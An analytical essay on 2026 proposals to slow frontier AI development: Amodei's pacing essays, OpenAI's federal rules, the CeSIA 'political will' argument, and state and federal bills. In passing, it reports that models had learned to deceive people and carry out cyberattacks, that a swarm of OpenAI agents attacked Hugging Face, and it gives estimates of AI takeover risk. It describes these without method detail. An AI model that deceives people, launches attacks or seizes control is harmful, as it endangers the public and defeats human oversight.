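| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training models above GPT-4's level for at least six months | Laboratories, then governments | A "verifiable" pause, but no method |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Develop tools for slowing AI later | US government | No method, since the tools do not exist yet |
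| Lehane, 9 September 2026 | Mandatory safety rules based on what models can do | Congress, and states until it acts | Independent assessments, monitoring and incident reports |
| Amodei, 12 September 2026 | Slow the improvement of models | AI companies, then governments | Outside evaluators working inside each company |
| Amodei, 30 November 2026 | A waiting period and power to block unsafe models | Legislators | Compulsory tests, audits and embedded evaluators |

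The 2026 proposals called for less immediate restraint than the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 wanted companies to stop at once, but they explained in more detail how outsiders could check compliance. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed giving evaluators much the same access as employees, and compared them to the supervisors some governments place inside banks. Evaluators could check whether a company was following its own safety practices while it trained a model, and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. Limits on the pace of progress would come next, first by agreement among companies in democratic countries, and then with authoritarian governments if possible.

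Amodei gave two reasons for changing his position. AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Because both developments came in the same few months, readers cannot tell from his essay whether the attack or the faster progress mattered more.

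He also said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because it "made little sense back then", when he thought researchers could not have used the time well. He compared studying the models of 2023 to learn about dangerous agents to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, models could deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could examine real examples.

This is a good argument about laboratory research, but a pause could have had other uses. The 2023 letter called on laboratories and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules, which did not require dangerous models. Amodei himself says that a slower pace would give the public time to debate how to use AI, and the public could have used that time in 2023 as well.

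*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for a law. The most unusual would limit how fast companies can use AI to build better AI. After finishing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60–90 days before using it to develop the next one, although it could use the model for safety work in the meantime. An agency could extend the wait. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could also block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.

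Even if companies could build models instantly, a 60–90 day wait would limit them to four to six generations a year. Anthropic has imposed a wait of only 14 days on itself, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. On the same assumption, that would allow 26 generations a year.

Andrew Yoon of the safety organisation CivAI thought even the longer wait was too short, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project objected more fundamentally to approving models one at a time. They argued that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so companies could receive official approval while they continue dangerous work.

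Elon Musk supported Amodei's first essay but said companies were more likely to withhold new abilities from the public than to slow their research, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding models would do little to address Amodei's main fear, since a company could use an unreleased model to build the next one.

### Old ideas and missing citations

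The documents of 2026 cited little of the older literature. The employees cited no research, unlike the Future of Life Institute, which had listed twelve works in one footnote. Lehane referred almost entirely to statements and research by OpenAI, apart from bills and a letter about open models. In the opening part of his September essay, Amodei linked mostly to work by Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, an organisation that tests AI models. He linked to the pause letter in order to disagree with it.

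Amodei's November essay links to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 paper he co-wrote about accidents, but does not name it or discuss its five research problems. He refers to it to show that he was working on AI risk long before he founded Anthropic. Kokotajlo and his co-authors similarly used Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast to show that people should take their new work seriously.

Amodei's proposal to hold back dangerous models also has a precedent. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, described four ways for companies to stop work when a model proved dangerous. They ranged from a voluntary pause under public pressure to a law requiring companies to test their models and pause if they found dangerous capabilities. Amodei's proposed law resembles the strictest version, but the resemblance is poor evidence that he took the idea from the paper. Anthropic's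 safety policy already tied extra safeguards to capability thresholds, so he could have developed the idea from that.

The House's FRONTIER Act borrows a threshold from Biden's 2023 executive order, covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill is bipartisan and has a Republican sponsor, although a Republican president revoked Biden's order.

Utah's HB 286 had the same threshold. It also placed its heaviest duties on developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue and gave them 15 days to report safety incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). California's SB 53 has almost the same revenue limit and the same deadline. These three similarities are strong evidence that the Utah bill drew on California's law or on a shared model.

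There is less evidence that readers returned to the older books. The journalist Dylan Matthews dismissed AI risk after attending an effective altruism conference in 2015, a year after Bostrom's "Superintelligence" came out. He later wrote in *Vox* that he had been wrong. According to henryaj's *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, Matthews admitted he had not taken the idea seriously because it seemed weird.

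Henryaj wrote about Matthews's change of mind just after the attack on Hugging Face, before outsiders knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Years of progress in AI explain the change better than the incident does. It is also evidence only that one journalist reconsidered an old argument, not that people were reading Bostrom again.

Henryaj argues that the AI industry used an early safety technique to speed up the development that its inventors feared. Paul Christiano and Amodei helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback as a way to align AI, and companies then used it to turn language models into useful assistants. Henryaj accepts that others might have found the same method anyway.

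### Political will or better proposals?

A few weeks before the Hugging Face attack became public, the head of the French think tank CeSIA published *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). The author argues that experts already know enough to reduce the danger considerably, but that few people in power believe in the danger. The author estimates that most of the world's 100–1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, and acknowledges an interest because CeSIA organises such conversations.

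The case rests partly on estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. He put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if governments and companies make roughly the present effort, and at 7% if governments enforce a strong international agreement and slow AI down. He later raised the lower figure to 19%. The estimated reduction therefore changed from

(45 − 7) ÷ 45 ≈ 84%

to

(45 − 19) ÷ 45 ≈ 58%

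These are one researcher's guesses. Political will alone would not achieve the whole reduction, because governments would also need reliable ways to check that everyone was obeying the agreement.

CeSIA has more concrete evidence about awareness. It searched 1,534 written submissions to a UN discussion on AI governance and found "cyber" in 518, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. The search matched exact words, so it missed submissions that described the same danger in other words. After a reader pointed this out, the author accepted that about 7% of the submissions raised some concern about losing control of AI, though fewer than 1% discussed extinction or a similar disaster.

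In the US, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from "a handful" in early 2023. The post gives a doubling time of about 5.5 months, which does not fit these figures. If "a handful" means five, growth to 40 over about 40 months would mean doubling about every 13 months.

The author doubts that incidents will change people's minds without preparation. People must already know what would count as a warning, recognise it quickly and see what to do next. Mythos helped CeSIA talk to officials about hacking, but many asked whether it was "just hype", and few went on to consider the possibility of losing control of AI.

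Specialists were already discussing the argument in 2022. A forum post that year urged people to move from technical research to "buying time," and Katja Grace wrote about slowing AI that December. According to the CeSIA post, the usual reply was that clumsy outreach would backfire.

Some objections concern what advocates would ask for once officials were listening. Richard Ngo has argued that raising awareness without concrete proposals can make matters worse, for example by encouraging people to start new AI companies. Dean Ball, who works on policy at OpenAI, fears that acting early could lock in bad rules. But he signed the employees' letter because he thought it negligent to have no plan for slowing down if necessary.

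The two sides disagree most clearly about verification. The employees wrote that more research is needed before anyone can act, because the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of AI. CeSIA's head thinks basic methods of checking are good enough to start with, and points to simpler measures that governments have yet to require, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA to stop people from buying the ingredients for a dangerous virus. California's legislature had passed a bill on this by early September, and Lehane endorsed it.

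Congress already had a draft proposal more than a month before the July attack. On 4 June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. They introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, within days of the attack becoming public, but it had not passed by December. Utah's HB 286 was also a detailed proposal, and a state House committee approved it without dissent. It died in the state Senate after the White House told the majority leader there that the bill was "unfixable".

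Therefore, neither a prepared text nor public concern was enough. The two sides are closer than the title of the CeSIA post suggests. The post recommends that advocates prepare analysis and build relationships before the next crisis, and acknowledges that CeSIA was too slow to make full use of the attention to Mythos.

In November more than two dozen House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, according to Lau and colleagues. It plans to investigate serious AI failures quickly and advise Congress on how to respond. That could help legislators connect the next incident to a proposal while people are still paying attention.

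### Promises, bills and laws

Trump at first rejected a slowdown. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back. The newspaper had grounds for suspicion, because Amodei also wanted tighter limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

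The US and China still agreed to hold a regular dialogue, which the US announced on 25 September along with a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Four days later Trump signed the accord, which no court can enforce, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

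| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January | Law |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Law |
| Connecticut's SB 5 | Governor has signed it | Law |
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan is rewriting it | Bill |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Before Congress since September | Bill |
| White House accord | Six companies have signed | Promise |
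| US–China incident channel | Washington has announced it | Agreement between governments |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | They have begun work | Promise |

The table leaves out the strongest federal action of the year, which officials took under existing powers. Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). The government could therefore restrict a model without a new AI law, but it published few rules for doing so.

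States continued to pass laws, with mixed results. Connecticut's governor signed SB 5 although the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, had asked him to veto it. But Colorado, facing lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department over its 2024 AI Act, replaced the act in May before any court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC said the new version dropped many important requirements on safety and testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

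Congress still had to decide whether a federal law should override state AI laws. The June draft would have blocked some of them for three years, and 203 state legislators signed a letter that month opposing a freeze of that length. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

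After Democrats won both houses in November, Trahan announced changes to the bill that would let stricter state laws remain in force, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she may proceed without him. The election probably explains the changes better than the July attack does, though the attack may have made the bill more urgent.

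A bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would go much further, permanently banning AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pausing advanced development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. Of the 2026 proposals, it is the closest to the pause letter, but it is stricter because its pause would have no fixed end.

Restrictions on chip sales to China had a better chance of passing before the end of the year. Several chip bills were already before Congress in November, when a scandal broke over Nvidia's dealings with China. The scandal increased support for the restrictions, and leaders of both parties in the House backed adding them to the annual defence bill. Although the scandal was about espionage and trade rather than dangerous AI, it gave the chip bills' sponsors an opening that the Hugging Face attack had not given sponsors of safety bills.

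### What the companies stood to gain

Voluntary promises suit companies because they can choose the terms and change them later. Amodei said Anthropic would postpone the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, but he called this and the other measures experiments rather than permanent commitments. Even so, this went further than the response to the 2023 pause letter, when no leading laboratory announced a delay.

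Anthropic's commitment on evaluators has already proved hard to keep in full. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, companies are letting evaluators in but withholding some of the access employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace. A general slowdown could help the leading company stay ahead. But OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, also supported the plan and promised to admit evaluators. Anthropic's lead cannot explain OpenAI's support, although both companies could gain if slower progress made it harder for smaller rivals to catch up.

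Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the November essay, according to Parekh. This is only one morning's trading, but it suggests that investors did not expect the proposed speed limit to hurt the company, and that a chief executive can call for restraint without alarming shareholders.

OpenAI's proposals also combined new duties with limits that suited the company. Lehane wanted mandatory rules for the few frontier laboratories, including OpenAI. He also wanted Congress to adopt safeguards that several states already shared, an approach he called "reverse federalism". OpenAI had backed those state laws, so Congress would start from rules the company had already accepted.

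Anthropic's lobbying is harder to reconcile with what its chief executive wrote. Amodei said in November that a federal law should set a minimum and let states go further. A month earlier, Anthropic had supported an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and stopped the government from blocking dangerous models unless catastrophe was imminent. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, said this was the only federal bill Anthropic had backed. He suggested writing the law Amodei's essay describes and then asking Anthropic to say publicly whether the company supports it.
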